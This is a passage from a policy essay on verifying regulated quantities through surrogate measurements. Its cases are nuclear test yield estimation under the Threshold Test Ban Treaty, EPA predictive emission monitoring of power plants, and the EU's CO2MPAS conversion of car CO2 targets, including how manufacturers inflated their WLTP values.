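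Random error also makes some legal tests appear to break the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half its tests will have estimated yields above that. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that the same method put about as many American tests above 150 kilotons. All the Soviet estimates were within the range expected if the true yields were 150 kilotons or less.

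Analysts could reduce the random error by combining estimates from several kinds of seismic wave. In Nevada, estimates from P waves alone had an uncertainty factor of 1.45. Two methods based on other waves had larger factors, 1.74 and 2.13, but a weighted average of all three methods reduced the factor to 1.33. Most seismologists expected the same approach to give a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 at the Soviet site. The difference from Nevada came from the bias correction, whose error is the same for every Soviet test and so does not average out.

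Removing that error required calibrating the estimates with signals from explosions at the Soviet site whose yields were known independently. The original treaty required each country to hand over data, including yields, for two tests from each geologically distinct area. But the exchange depended on ratification, which senators held back partly because they doubted the yield estimates. The countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

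### Measuring beside the explosion

The Reagan administration instead wanted American teams to use a technique called CORRTEX at the Soviet site. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the weapon and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and equipment at the surface records how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the engineers can calculate the yield from the speed. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons.

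CORRTEX, which officials described as a direct measurement, is also a surrogate, because it converts the movement of rock into a yield with a formula based on American tests. Its advantage over seismic estimates is that the signal crosses ten metres of rock that engineers can examine, instead of thousands of kilometres that they cannot. But because the distance is so short, for yields near 150 kilotons an error of one metre in the distance between cable and weapon changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

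The result also depends on which part of the recording the engineers use. Van der Vink and Paine give the example of Piledriver, an American test of 62 kilotons in granite. One time window gives an average estimate of 110 kilotons, while a narrower one gives 60. Engineers knew which window to use because they had experience with that rock and that size of explosion, but they had no such experience in Kazakhstan.

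The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic estimates would be about as accurate as CORRTEX once the Soviet site was calibrated. It suggested calibrating the site by using CORRTEX on a few explosions, after which foreign teams would no longer need to attend every test. Administration witnesses called the report flawed but did not supply technical evidence when a congressional committee asked for it.

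Van der Vink and Paine believe that the administration promoted CORRTEX partly to delay a complete test ban, since a cable beside an announced explosion cannot detect a secret one. A former Defense Department official wrote much the same in 1988. Neither van der Vink nor Paine was neutral, though, as van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had paid for American scientists to set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site.

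### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the two governments agreed to try the methods on the same explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country exploded a weapon at its own site while a team from the other measured the yield with equipment close to the blast. The American test took place in Nevada, and the Soviet one followed in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the yield of the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Estimates from Soviet seismic stations far from the site put it at 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department said that the test had conformed to the treaty, but a Soviet news report pointed out that the method the United States preferred had recorded an American violation.

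With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton test could be measured at about 108 to 182 kilotons, so the two results are compatible. The American officials who dismissed the high reading were probably right, but they were allowing for error in the measurement of their own test, which their government had been slow to do for Soviet tests.

The experiment was a form of bridging, because seismic stations recorded explosions whose yields engineers had also measured at the test site. The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests and allowed it to publish them together with the result from Kazakhstan. The American government refused to release the figures, so outside scientists could not make full use of the experiment.

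In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier tests. A Norwegian seismic station had recorded Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust and so avoid the deeper rock, from four of the more recent tests. The yields estimated from these waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields. Ringdal (1989) found that P-wave magnitudes scattered far more for the same four explosions. The P-wave magnitudes also differed by 0.13 units between the southwest and northeast of the Shagan River area. At a slope of 0.75, that offset changes a yield estimate by about 50 percent. Four explosions are too few to determine the offset precisely, but they suggest that even one test site may need more than one calibration.

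### The 1990 protocol and the remaining doubt

The two countries agreed on new verification protocols in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, a country could measure the other's explosion with hydrodynamic equipment, such as CORRTEX, and with seismic stations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

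This trigger depends on a forecast by the country doing the test, much as notification under the EU AI Act begins with a developer's own estimate. Setting the trigger at a third of the limit makes the forecast much safer to rely on. To exceed 150 kilotons without on-site measurement, a country would have to understate the planned yield at least threefold, and signals recorded at distant stations, interpreted with a calibrated formula, would almost certainly reveal the discrepancy.

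American teams never measured a Soviet test under these rules, because the Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

The American government never fully withdrew its accusation. In February 1990, President George H. W. Bush's administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and reported instead that "past evidence suggested" a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. That wording left open whether the tests had in fact exceeded it or the evidence had been misinterpreted.

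With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 175-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 kilotons or less about one time in eight, so a few tests somewhat over the limit could have escaped notice. A 300-kiloton test would almost never be estimated that low. The Office of Technology Assessment also argues that a government with large violations to hide would have had good reason to refuse calibration of its test site, yet the Soviet Union agreed to let Americans calibrate the site, which also let them recalculate the yield of every test already carried out there.

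## Power-plant emissions calculated by a model instead of measured

Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules let some American power plants replace the instruments in their chimneys with a model that calculates emissions. The owner must first run the model alongside an accepted measurement and show that the two agree. By contrast, the United States judged Soviet nuclear tests for 12 years with a formula that nobody had checked against a measurement at the Soviet site.

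Power plants that burn fuel at high temperatures produce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain and smog. EPA's *Overview* (2015) explains that the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 required the power companies they covered to install instruments that continuously monitor the gas in the stack. A predictive emission monitoring system calculates a concentration or an emission rate from readings such as fuel flow, temperatures and valve positions, without sampling the gas. EPA allows the calculation to use an equation, a graph or a computer program.

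A system that calculates a plant's emissions is usually an emulator, and its calibration set is the plant's own past operation, recorded while an instrument was measuring the stack gas. EPA calls the fitting "training". The pollution limit stays the same when the model replaces the instrument. EPA changes limits through separate rules, such as EPA (2026), which set new nitrogen oxide standards for new, modified and rebuilt gas turbines.

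Regulators had already accepted operating data in place of emission readings. According to *The future of gas turbine compliance monitoring*, the first federal standards for gas turbines, in 1979, required tests at only four loads. If a turbine used water or steam to reduce nitrogen oxides, the tests produced a curve showing how much to inject at each fuel flow. An inspector could then check the injection rate, but nobody calculated hourly emissions.

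Two sets of rules now cover predictive systems. Performance Specification 16 (PS-16) applies when a plant uses one to show that it meets an emission limit. Part 75 of the federal air regulations applies to programmes in which companies trade emission allowances. EPA first proposed PS-16 for both uses, but it removed trading programmes from the specification after companies objected, according to EPA's *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009). No federal rule required predictive systems at the time, and plants wanted them mainly because they can cost less than instruments.

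### Fixing the range before the test

Under EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017), the owner first lists the model's inputs, normally at least three, with a minimum and maximum for each. These ranges form the operating envelope, and the owner must support them with development data, vendor information, or engineering calculations. Without that support, the plant can use the model only within the ranges covered during the certification test.

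The owner must also disclose how the model works, by making the paired training data available if the model was fitted by regression or by stating the assumptions if it was derived from physics. The plant may burn only fuels that the owner has evaluated with the model.

Weather is an exception to the principle of testing the whole range, because nobody can set the humidity for a test. The owner has to work out how humidity affects emissions and extrapolate to the conditions expected later.

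Training must end before certification begins, so that the model is tested on data it was not fitted to. Engineers then measure the stack gas by a reference method, the method a rule treats as authoritative, while the model estimates emissions for the same minutes. They do this at a low load (no more than half the maximum), a high load (at least 80 percent of the maximum), and one in between.

A system that decides whether a plant complies needs at least nine test runs at each of three loads, or 27 in total. One that only reports periods of excess emissions needs three at each load. With continuous sampling, a run lasts at least 21 minutes, so 27 runs take about nine and a half hours. The owner may do extra runs and discard up to three at each load, as long as nine remain. An owner who does 12 runs at a load can therefore drop the worst quarter, which makes the test somewhat easier to pass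 than it looks.

### A relative-accuracy calculation

Relative accuracy combines the average error with an allowance for chance:

RA = 100 × (|d| + cc) / M

where d is the average difference between the reference readings and the model's estimates, and M is the average reference reading. The allowance for chance is

cc = t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs and t comes from a statistical table. For nine runs, t is 2.306. A lower RA is better.

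The readings below are invented, in parts per million (ppm) of nitrogen oxides, for nine runs at the middle load.

| Run | Reference method | Model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 118 | 114 | 4 |
| 2 | 122 | 116 | 6 |
| 3 | 115 | 113 | 2 |
| 4 | 125 | 117 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 115 | 5 |
| 6 | 117 | 114 | 3 |
| 7 | 123 | 116 | 7 |
| 8 | 119 | 115 | 4 |
| 9 | 121 | 115 | 6 |
| Average | 120 | 115 | 5 |

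The differences have a standard deviation of 1.94, so cc is 2.306 × 1.94 / 3, or 1.49. The relative accuracy is then

100 × (5 + 1.49) / 120 = 5.4 percent.

The pass mark depends on how much the plant emits:

| Emissions during the test | Pass mark |
| --- | --- |
| Above 100 ppm | Relative accuracy of 10 percent or less |
| 10 to 100 ppm | Relative accuracy of 20 percent or less |
| Below 10 ppm | Average difference of 2 ppm or less |

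The hypothetical system passes at this load, but it would also have to pass at the other two. EPA loosened the pass marks for cleaner plants because errors in the reference method become important at low concentrations. EPA acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2016) that the section containing these marks had an error, and it lists the marks it intended.

If a plant emits less than half its limit, the engineers divide by the limit instead of by M. If the limit in the example were 300 ppm, the same errors would give an RA of 6.49 / 300, or 2.2 percent. This leniency is sensible for checking compliance, because an error of a few parts per million cannot push such a plant over its limit. It would be a poor rule for a trading programme, in which plants must account for every ton they emit.

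### Bias, variance and correlation

A system that decides compliance has to go through three more tests, and the invented one runs into trouble with the first. The bias test compares the average difference with the allowance for chance at the middle load. Here the average difference is 5 and the allowance 1.49, so the model's low readings are unlikely to be an accident. The owner can still use it, but must multiply every later estimate by a correction factor:

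B = 1 + 5 / 115 = 1.043

An estimate of 115 ppm becomes 120. If the plant's limit were 118 ppm, the correction would turn an apparent pass into a violation.

The variance test, or F-test, divides the variance of the model's estimates by that of the reference readings. The model fails if the ratio is too high to be due to chance, which with nine runs means above about 3.4. In the example the variances are 1.5 and 9.75, a ratio of 0.15. (At such low variation EPA substitutes a minimum value for the reference method, which makes the ratio lower still.)

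Neither this test nor relative accuracy would detect a model whose readings hardly respond to changes at the plant. A model that gave 115 ppm for all nine runs would pass the F-test because its variance would be zero. It would also pass on relative accuracy, which would be 6.2 percent at this load. Testing at three loads makes it much harder for such a model to pass, and the correlation test checks for the problem directly by requiring a correlation, r, of at least 0.8 between the two sets of readings over all the runs at all loads.

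EPA waives the correlation test if a plant's emissions barely change with its operation. Commenters had pointed out that a good model could fail the test at such a plant because there was little variation to predict. The waiver is reasonable, but it removes the test for plants where a constant would predict emissions nearly as well as a model.

### A month of paired hours under Part 75

A company that trades allowances has to do much more. eCFR's *Alternative Monitoring Systems* requires a demonstration over 720 hours of operation, equivalent to a month of continuous running, in which the model runs alongside a certified instrument or a reference method. The owner has to supply paired readings for at least 90 percent of those hours and may not fill gaps with substitute data.

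The model must pass an F-test, a test for bias and a correlation test, again with a pass mark of 0.8. The owner must also show it can supply valid hourly figures for 95 percent of operating hours over a year. If the model passes for one fuel but fails for another, the owner can collect up to 1,440 more hours of data and repeat the tests on the whole set.

Some commenters suggested a similarly long trial for PS-16, but EPA replied that this would make predictive systems economically impractical for ordinary compliance. The same kind of model therefore needs about nine hours of sampling under PS-16 and 720 hours under the other set of rules.

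EPA generally approves predictive monitoring systems for emissions trading plant by plant. On 5 April 2006, for example, it issued separate approvals for an industrial power plant in Dearborn and a MeadWestvaco board mill. An owner can also apply on behalf of a class of similar units, as NRG Texas Power did in 2007 for two of its eight turbines at one station, according to EPA's *Updated Approval of the Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems* (2015). A class approval reduces testing but relies on similar units behaving alike.

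### Checks after approval

Until 2009, plants that used predictive systems outside the trading programmes had only informal guidance from EPA to follow. EPA's *Example Specifications and Test Procedures for Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems* (2020), a later copy of that guidance, states that the tests were not designed to judge a system over an extended period. Under PS-16 an owner has continuing duties:

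| When | What the owner does |
| --- | --- |
| Every day | Checks each input for faulty sensors |
| Every quarter | Compares at least three half-hour readings with the model's estimates |
| Every year | Repeats the relative-accuracy test with at least nine runs at normal load |
| After a failed audit or a significant change | Certifies the system again |

The yearly test replaces that quarter's audit. After a full year of passes, the owner can do one mid-year audit the next year instead of quarterly audits, until the system fails.

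Three commenters asked EPA to drop the quarterly audits, and one of them argued that predictive systems are inherently reliable. EPA answered that it knew of no data to support this and that a model's performance, like an instrument's, depends on conditions that change. Other commenters objected to the portable analysers that owners can use for these audits, arguing that a device accurate to 20 percent cannot show that a model is accurate to 10 percent. EPA cited a study in which portable analysers agreed well with standard methods at two gas-fired plants. Two plants are weak evidence for a general rule, but an owner who distrusts the analyser can use the reference method instead.

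EPA attaches stricter conditions to Part 75 approvals. Its *Approval of the Predictive Emission Monitoring System Installed on Unit 2* (2009), for a gas turbine in Cambridge, Minnesota, requires an audit in every month with at least 56 hours of operation, each under different conditions from the last if practicable. Once a day, the operator reruns the model on a set of old inputs and checks that the output has not changed by more than 0.002 pounds of nitrogen oxides per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel. This daily check can confirm that nobody has altered the software, but not that the model still matches the turbine.

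The software also compares each sensor with several others every minute and calculates a replacement value for any that seems to have failed. To set the alarm, engineers disable one sensor at a time and see how far the estimate moves. If the largest change exceeds 10 percent, any single sensor failure must trigger the alarm. Otherwise, they test pairs of sensors.

### Leaving the calibrated range

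When an input goes outside the envelope, a PS-16 plant can't use the resulting estimates to show compliance. The specification assigns no other value to those hours, so how they are treated depends on the regulation that set the limit.

Part 75 approvals specify what a plant must report when a turbine runs outside the range its model was calibrated for. If the Cambridge turbine goes 5 percent or more beyond that range for long enough to invalidate an hour's data, the plant must report its maximum potential emission rate, 0.315 pounds per million Btu, until the next valid hour. That would be more than six times the turbine's normal rate if it normally emitted 0.05 pounds. The owner therefore has a reason to avoid running where the model is untested, or to extend the calibration to cover those conditions.

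The envelope can exclude a turbine's full rated power. EPA describes the Cambridge turbine as a 176-megawatt unit, but its envelope stops at 165 megawatts, or about 173 with the 5 percent tolerance. Running at full rated power would therefore put the turbine outside the envelope.

Separate limits on each input would miss cases where every input is in range but the combination is new. For example, the training data might include low fuel flow only with cool exhaust, and high fuel flow only with hot exhaust. Low flow with hot exhaust, which might mean a fault, would then pass both limits even though the training data contained no such case. The Cambridge software therefore searches its training data for a similar combination of the critical inputs, with a tolerance of at most 5 percent of each input's range. If it finds none, that minute's estimate is invalid.

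Changes to the plant have the same effect as leaving the range. Under PS-16, an owner must recertify the system after modifying the process, changing the emission controls or adding a new way of operating, and also when the turbine has aged enough to affect emissions significantly. The deadline is 60 operating days or 180 calendar days after the change, whichever comes first. The Cambridge plant must report the maximum rate from the hour after the change until the system passes recertification.

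Recertification at Cambridge requires at least 30 runs at each of three loads. But a footnote lets the owner calculate relative accuracy from the same reference readings used to retrain the model. A model is nearly always more accurate on data it was fitted to, so this is a weaker test than the one PS-16 prescribes.

### Results from working plants

When EPA set the 10 percent limit, companies complained that instruments doing the same job had to meet only a 20 percent limit. EPA replied that the 20 percent limit dated from the 1970s, and that the overwhelming majority of installed predictive systems in its data could repeatedly meet 10 percent. This evidence supports the stricter limit, but it is selective because it comes from systems that plants had already chosen to install.

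EPA's *Request for Approval of Alternative Monitoring Systems for Units G1 through G7* (2012) covers seven gas turbines at a station in Arkansas. Each turbine's emissions model ran alongside a certified instrument for more than 720 operating hours. All seven models passed, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.96 and reported relative accuracies of 1.4 to 3.2 percent.

The reported relative accuracies probably overstate how accurate the model is. Rows labelled "variance" in the results appear to contain averages, because the difference between them matches the reported mean difference almost exactly. If so, the PS-16 formula gives relative accuracies of 2.5 to 7.1 percent on the same hourly data, which would still put every turbine under 10 percent.

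The model's estimates were much less accurate for individual hours than for averages. The hourly differences had standard deviations of 16 to 40 percent of average emissions, but most of that scatter cancels out over more than 650 hours of data. The scatter therefore matters little for a trading programme, which adds up emissions over a season or a year, but the model would be unreliable for determining whether a plant broke a limit in a particular hour.

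The bias test is also one-sided, because EPA corrects only models that understate emissions. Three of the Arkansas models overstated emissions by 3 to 5 percent, well beyond the allowance for chance, and passed without a correction. The American panel that chose a small correction for Soviet tests was similarly cautious, but here the owner knows the formula and can retrain a model that overstates emissions.

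Six of the seven turbines were the same General Electric model at the same site, yet this group had both the lowest and the highest correlation. Similar machines evidently don't guarantee similar errors, which is a reason to be careful with class approvals.

EPA had also commissioned field tests in 2004. In data from two turbines (720 paired hours for one and 830 for the other), most samples of 30 pairs passed the same combination of tests as the full set, so EPA accepts 30 runs per load for recertification. The field tests also showed that emissions depended strongly on certain operating conditions, so EPA insists on covering the full range of conditions.

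### Unusual operation and hidden faults

Critics mainly object that predictive systems fail when a plant does something unusual, which is often when it pollutes most. EPA says training enables a model to predict emissions when "familiar combinations of parameters" occur. The model has no basis for predicting emissions from unfamiliar combinations, whereas an instrument in the stack measures emissions in either case.

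A model can still work during unusual operation if its training data include it. Of the 720 hours tested at Cambridge, 542 were start-up and shutdown periods, when the turbine's low-emission burners were not in their normal mode. The model was clearly worse in those hours but still passed. Its correlation was 0.85 for those hours, against 0.95 for the whole set. In terms of r squared, it captured about 73 percent of the variation in emissions during start-up and shutdown and 91 percent overall.

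The owner can't rely on the model outside its envelope, the range of conditions included in its training, and under Part 75 has to report the maximum rate there. This addresses the criticism that the model may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions well, as long as the sensors detect the difference.

The model and its daily checks may miss a fault that doesn't change the model's inputs. For example, a worn fuel nozzle could raise nitrogen oxides by 30 percent while the sensors work, the inputs stay in range and their combination is familiar. The model's estimate would stay the same, and the daily checks would find nothing. Only an audit, with a new measurement in the stack, would reveal the fault. That could take up to a month at Cambridge, about three months under PS-16, or six for a plant that has qualified for less frequent audits. An instrument would have shown the increase within the hour.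 This delay is the main drawback of replacing the instrument, and it makes the audits, which some companies wanted to abolish, the most important of the continuing duties.

Engineers can audit a plant's emissions model because the plant is still there. If they doubt the model, they can put a probe in the stack, run the turbine at the load in question and compare the model's output with the measured emissions again. A developer cannot do the same for a finished training run, because repeating the run to count operations that nobody logged could cost tens of millions of dollars. Paired tests for training compute would therefore have to take place during training.

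## European car CO2 targets when the test procedure changed

In 2017 the European Union replaced the laboratory test behind its carbon dioxide (CO2) targets for cars. Most cars emit more on the new test than on the old one, so the EU had to adjust the limits, which EPA did not have to do for power plants.

The targets apply to the average emissions of all the new cars a manufacturer sells in a year. From 2020 the target for the whole market was 95 grams of CO2 per kilometre (g/km). Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, give the formula for a single manufacturer:

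target = 95 + 0.0333 × (M − 1,379.88)

where M is the average mass of its cars in kilograms. A manufacturer whose cars average 1,500 kg therefore has a target of 99 g/km.

Legislators chose these numbers for the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a test designed in the 1970s in which a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers for 11 km. Manufacturers learned to optimise their cars for it. *On the way to “real-world” CO2 values* (Dornoff, Tietge and Mock, 2020), a study from the International Council on Clean Transportation, reports that new cars emitted about 8 percent more on the road than their official figures in 2001 and about 39 percent more in 2017. The official figure had become a much less valid measure of emissions on the road, because a manufacturer could lower it without lowering those emissions by as much.

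The replacement, called the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), is about 23 km long, has more varied driving and counts the weight of optional equipment. New models had to pass it from September 2017. But Oeko-Institut's *Changeover NEDC to WLTP* explains that the law required targets on the new scale to be of "comparable stringency". The EU kept its targets on the old scale until the end of 2020 and then converted them. Before the conversion, it needed an old-cycle value for every car that had taken the new test.

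### How CO2MPAS calculated an old-cycle value

The Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote a simulation program called CO2MPAS, which takes a car's WLTP results and calculates what the car would have emitted on the NEDC. Dornoff and colleagues note that putting each car through both tests would have doubled the work, and that manufacturers could have tuned a car for one test and not the other.

The rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017). The manufacturer supplies the CO2 measured in each of the four phases of the WLTP, along with the car's technical details, such as engine size, gear ratios and weight. It also supplies recordings from the test, including the car's speed, engine speed, coolant temperature and battery current, mostly taken once per second.

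Arcidiacono, Pavlovic and colleagues (2018), in *Introduction to the CO2MPAS tool*, describe the calculation. The program first works out the power needed at the wheels at each moment:

P = (F0 + F1 × v + F2 × v² + m × a) × v

Here v is the car's speed, a its acceleration and m its mass. The three F terms describe the resistance from tyres, air and moving parts. If a 1,400 kg car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared and meeting 220 newtons of resistance, the total force is 920 newtons and the power is about 13 kilowatts. The program then adds losses in the gearbox and the power that the alternator and other equipment take from the engine.

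A second equation converts engine power into fuel. The program fits the equation's constants so that the simulated car matches the measured CO2 in the WLTP phases, then runs the same simulated car through the NEDC's speeds. CO2MPAS is therefore partly a calculation from physics, like the design formula for training compute, and partly an emulator. Refitting it to every car makes it less vulnerable to drift than one curve for all cars would be. The Commission could release a new version each September without revising results from earlier versions. The program did not cover hybrids, so manufacturers had to test them physically on both cycles.

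To keep the target equally strict, the simulation has to reproduce the old test's generous conditions as well as its speeds. It assumes tyres with about 2 mm less tread, which roll more easily, and a battery at least 99 percent charged, so that the engine uses less fuel for charging. Dornoff and colleagues object that the battery rule gave manufacturers full credit for a practice the new test prohibits. But manufacturers had used that practice under the old targets, and removing it would have made the 95 g/km target harder to reach.

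### Comparisons with physical tests

CO2MPAS began with tests of 20 cars, which a university laboratory in Thessaloniki and its partners ran on both cycles in 2014. Researchers fed the results into commercial simulation software and varied the operating conditions, which gave them about 8,000 test results for building the program. They then calibrated and validated it with another 48 physically tested cars.

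The measure of accuracy is the predicted NEDC value minus the measured one, divided by the measured one. Valverde, Fontaras and colleagues (2016) also used it in *CO2MPAS validation*. The developers aimed to predict the difference between a car's results on the two cycles to within 2 to 2.5 g/km. Arcidiacono and colleagues call the agreement with physical tests and other simulations very good, but the only accuracy figure they quote is that design aim.

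The developers' evidence is less extensive than it looks. Besides the 48 real cars, they used about 3,550 "synthetic" ones, whose emissions came from the commercial software. Agreement with the synthetic cars shows only that two programs give similar answers, and both could be wrong about a real car. The developers also used the 48 real cars throughout development and validation, whereas a power plant's owner must finish fitting a model before its certification test begins.

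### The 4 percent tolerance and the random tests

The manufacturer declared its own NEDC value, which was checked against a CO2MPAS simulation. If the simulated value was no more than 4 percent above the declared one, the declared value stood. Otherwise the manufacturer could accept the simulated value or ask for a physical test, which had the same 4 percent tolerance. If the car failed, a second test followed and the authority averaged the two. The average of the measurements replaced the declared value only after a third test.

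Officials meant the 4 percent margin to cover errors in the simulation. Dornoff and colleagues point out that physical NEDC results repeat to within 1 percent, so the margin was far too wide for physical tests. Manufacturers test their cars during development and know roughly what they emit. A manufacturer that declared 100 g/km for a car that really emitted 103 might fail the simulation by bad luck but would probably pass the physical test.

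This was close to earlier practice. Under the old procedure, carmakers typically declared a value about 4 percent below the measured one, according to *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, from the BVRLA, a British vehicle-leasing association. The tolerance preserved another fault of the old scale during the transition.

Random physical tests protected against larger errors. After each simulation, the approval authority sent a summary file to a Commission server, which returned a random number from 0 to 99. A number of 90 or above meant a physical NEDC test, unless the authority had already tested the cars. The summary included the declared value, and a digital fingerprint tied the server's reply to that summary, so a manufacturer could not see the random number before deciding what to declare.

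Each draw covered a "family" of similar cars, represented by the variants that needed the most and least energy to drive the cycle. If a manufacturer cheated on one family, there was about a 10 percent chance that the family would be tested. If it cheated on 30, there was about a 96 percent chance that at least one of them would be tested.

The penalty also reached cars that nobody had tested. If any tested family emitted over 4 percent more than its declared value, or if the manufacturer had entered false data in its own favour, the Commission increased the manufacturer's whole fleet average. The increase was the average deviation of all its tested families, weighted by sales. Suppose an authority tested three families:

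| Cars sold | Measured value above declared value |
| --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 6 percent |
| 100,000 | 2 percent |
| 50,000 | 1 percent |

The weighted average is 2.75 percent, so a reported fleet average of 95 g/km would become 97.6 g/km. If a manufacturer stayed within 4 percent on every family, its reported average was not increased.

All these checks tested for NEDC values that were too low, not for WLTP values that were too high, because manufacturers normally have no reason to exaggerate their cars' emissions.

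### Converting the targets in 2021

The conversion gave manufacturers a reason. For 2021 to 2024, the Commission multiplied each manufacturer's old target by the ratio of its average WLTP value to its average NEDC value in 2020:

new target = old target × (WLTP average / NEDC average)

For a manufacturer with an old target of 95 g/km, a WLTP average of 120 g/km and an NEDC average of 100 g/km, the new target is 95 × 120/100, or 114 g/km. Later adjustments allowed for changes in the cars' mass.

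This is bridging, because the same cars have values on both scales. American officials converted an old limit on computer exports using a single Intel chip, whereas this conversion used a manufacturer's entire output for a year. But the manufacturer supplied both values, so it could gain from an inaccurate declaration in 2020. The table shows how, assuming the cars really average 120 on the new cycle and the manufacturer declares accurately again after 2020.

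| Declared values in 2020 | WLTP average | NEDC average | New target | Reduction then needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both accurate | 120 | 100 | 114 | 6 |
| WLTP 5 percent too high | 126 | 100 | 119.7 | 0.3 |
| NEDC 4 percent too low | 120 | 96 | 118.75 | 1.25 |
| Both | 126 | 96 | 124.7 | None |

Declaring WLTP values 5 percent too high lets the manufacturer avoid almost all the engineering it would otherwise have to do. The false values did not count against it in 2020, because the Commission still judged compliance on the NEDC. A low NEDC value helps the manufacturer meet the 2020 target and also raises the next one.

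A single ratio for the whole market would have weakened this incentive. If a manufacturer with a tenth of all sales inflated its values by 5 percent, the common ratio would rise by only about 0.5 percent. But a common ratio would have ignored differences between manufacturers in how much more their cars emit on the new cycle. In 2018 registrations, Dornoff and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.21, with a range from 1.15 for Hyundai to 1.24 for Nissan. At 1.21, an old target of 95 g/km becomes 115 g/km. Using each company's own ratio gives Hyundai about 109 g/km and Nissan about 118 g/km. The common ratio would therefore have relaxed Hyundai's target by nearly 6 g/km and tightened Nissan's by almost 3 g/km. Separate ratios avoided these shifts, so they were fairer if every company reported honestly.

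A manufacturer could also raise its ratio without misstating anything, by giving every car in a family the values of the family's most energy-hungry variant. That variant usually has a higher ratio because the WLTP counts the weight of optional equipment and the NEDC does not. Suppose a family averages 120 g/km on the WLTP and 100 g/km on the NEDC, but this variant scores 130 and 105. Using its values for every car raises the ratio from 1.20 to 1.24. It also adds 5 g/km to the family's NEDC average in 2020, a larger disadvantage for the manufacturer than over-declaring would bring.

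### The inflated values of 2018

In October 2017 the Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, published a paper on this incentive. The institute's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* (2018) says that the Commission had created the incentive unintentionally. The Commission had evidence of inflation by July 2018, when two commissioners sent EU legislators a letter and an informal briefing paper. The campaign group Transport & Environment obtained and published both documents (*European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests*).

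The Joint Research Centre had examined 114 sets of test data and found that manufacturers declared WLTP values 4.5 percent above the measured ones on average, and 13 percent above in the worst case. Some of this gap may have been legitimate, since Suarez and colleagues explain that a manufacturer relying on a single test must declare at least 1 percent more than the result to allow for uncertainty. That margin would account for less than a quarter of the average gap.

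Investigators also found manipulation of the tests themselves. Detailed data on two cars showed that the WLTP test had begun with a flat battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to recharge it. The system that switches the engine off at a standstill was disabled, and the driver used higher engine speeds than the gearshift rules required. The Commission estimated that these measures added about 5 percent to the measured values. It also found that another car was driven with different gearshift strategies on the two cycles.

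Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* combines the two methods. A car that should measure 100 g/km measures 105 after the manipulation, and declaring a value 4.5 percent higher raises the figure to about 110. The arithmetic is right, but this is a bad case, since the 4.5 percent is an average over 114 data sets and the 5 percent comes from two cars.

The inflated values mattered beyond 2024 because the Commission had proposed to set the 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from the 2021 level. Transport & Environment quotes the Commission's warning that a false starting point would "de facto reduce the level of ambition". A 15 percent cut from 114 g/km gives a target of 96.9 g/km, while the same cut from the inflated 119.7 g/km gives 101.7 g/km, so the inflation would have removed more than a quarter of the intended cut.

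Autovista24's *EU Commission wary of inflated CO2 levels in WLTP testing* reports that the manufacturers' association replied that this was not an industry-wide problem. The gap averaged 4.5 percent over 114 sets of data, so the problem is unlikely to have been confined to one or two companies, although the average alone doesn't show how many were involved.

Transport & Environment (2018) went further and inferred that manufacturers must have colluded, because many countries tax cars by their emissions and a company that inflated its values alone would lose customers. This inference is weak because, as Dornoff and colleagues note, manufacturers still mostly advertised NEDC values and buyers did not know what a normal WLTP value was. Each company also had its own ratio, so it could gain by inflating its values regardless of what its competitors did.

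### Measured values in place of declared ones

The Commission and the EU's legislators had to deal separately with false declarations and manipulated tests. Using measured values instead of declared ones removes the 4.5 percent gap between the two, but it does not correct the result for a car that started its test with a flat battery, because the flat battery raises the measured value itself.

The Commission changed the test conditions in December 2018. Fuel-saving technology meant to work during a test now had to be running on both cycles, and automatic cars had to use the same driving mode on both. Laboratories had to correct every WLTP result for changes in the battery's charge. For existing models still on sale in 2020, manufacturers had to show that their earlier tests had met these conditions. If they couldn't, they had to repeat the tests or, if only the battery correction was missing,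 recalculate the results.

Manufacturers also had to report the measured WLTP value of every new car registered in 2020. If a company missed the deadline, the Commission would assign each car the measured value of the variant in its family that needed the least energy, where one existed. That would lower the ratio, so withholding data could not loosen the targets. The Commission could also exclude families from the calculation if a manufacturer suddenly began using the heaviest variant's values for many of them.

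The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) then based the targets for 2025 onwards on measured values. These targets start from one figure for the whole market, which the Joint Research Centre calculated by multiplying 95 g/km by each manufacturer's ratio and taking a sales-weighted average of the results. Suarez and colleagues calculated 110.1 g/km from data on 11.4 million cars. Cutting that figure by 15 percent gives the 2025 target of 93.6 g/km, and cutting it by 55 percent gives the 2030 target of 49.5 g/km.

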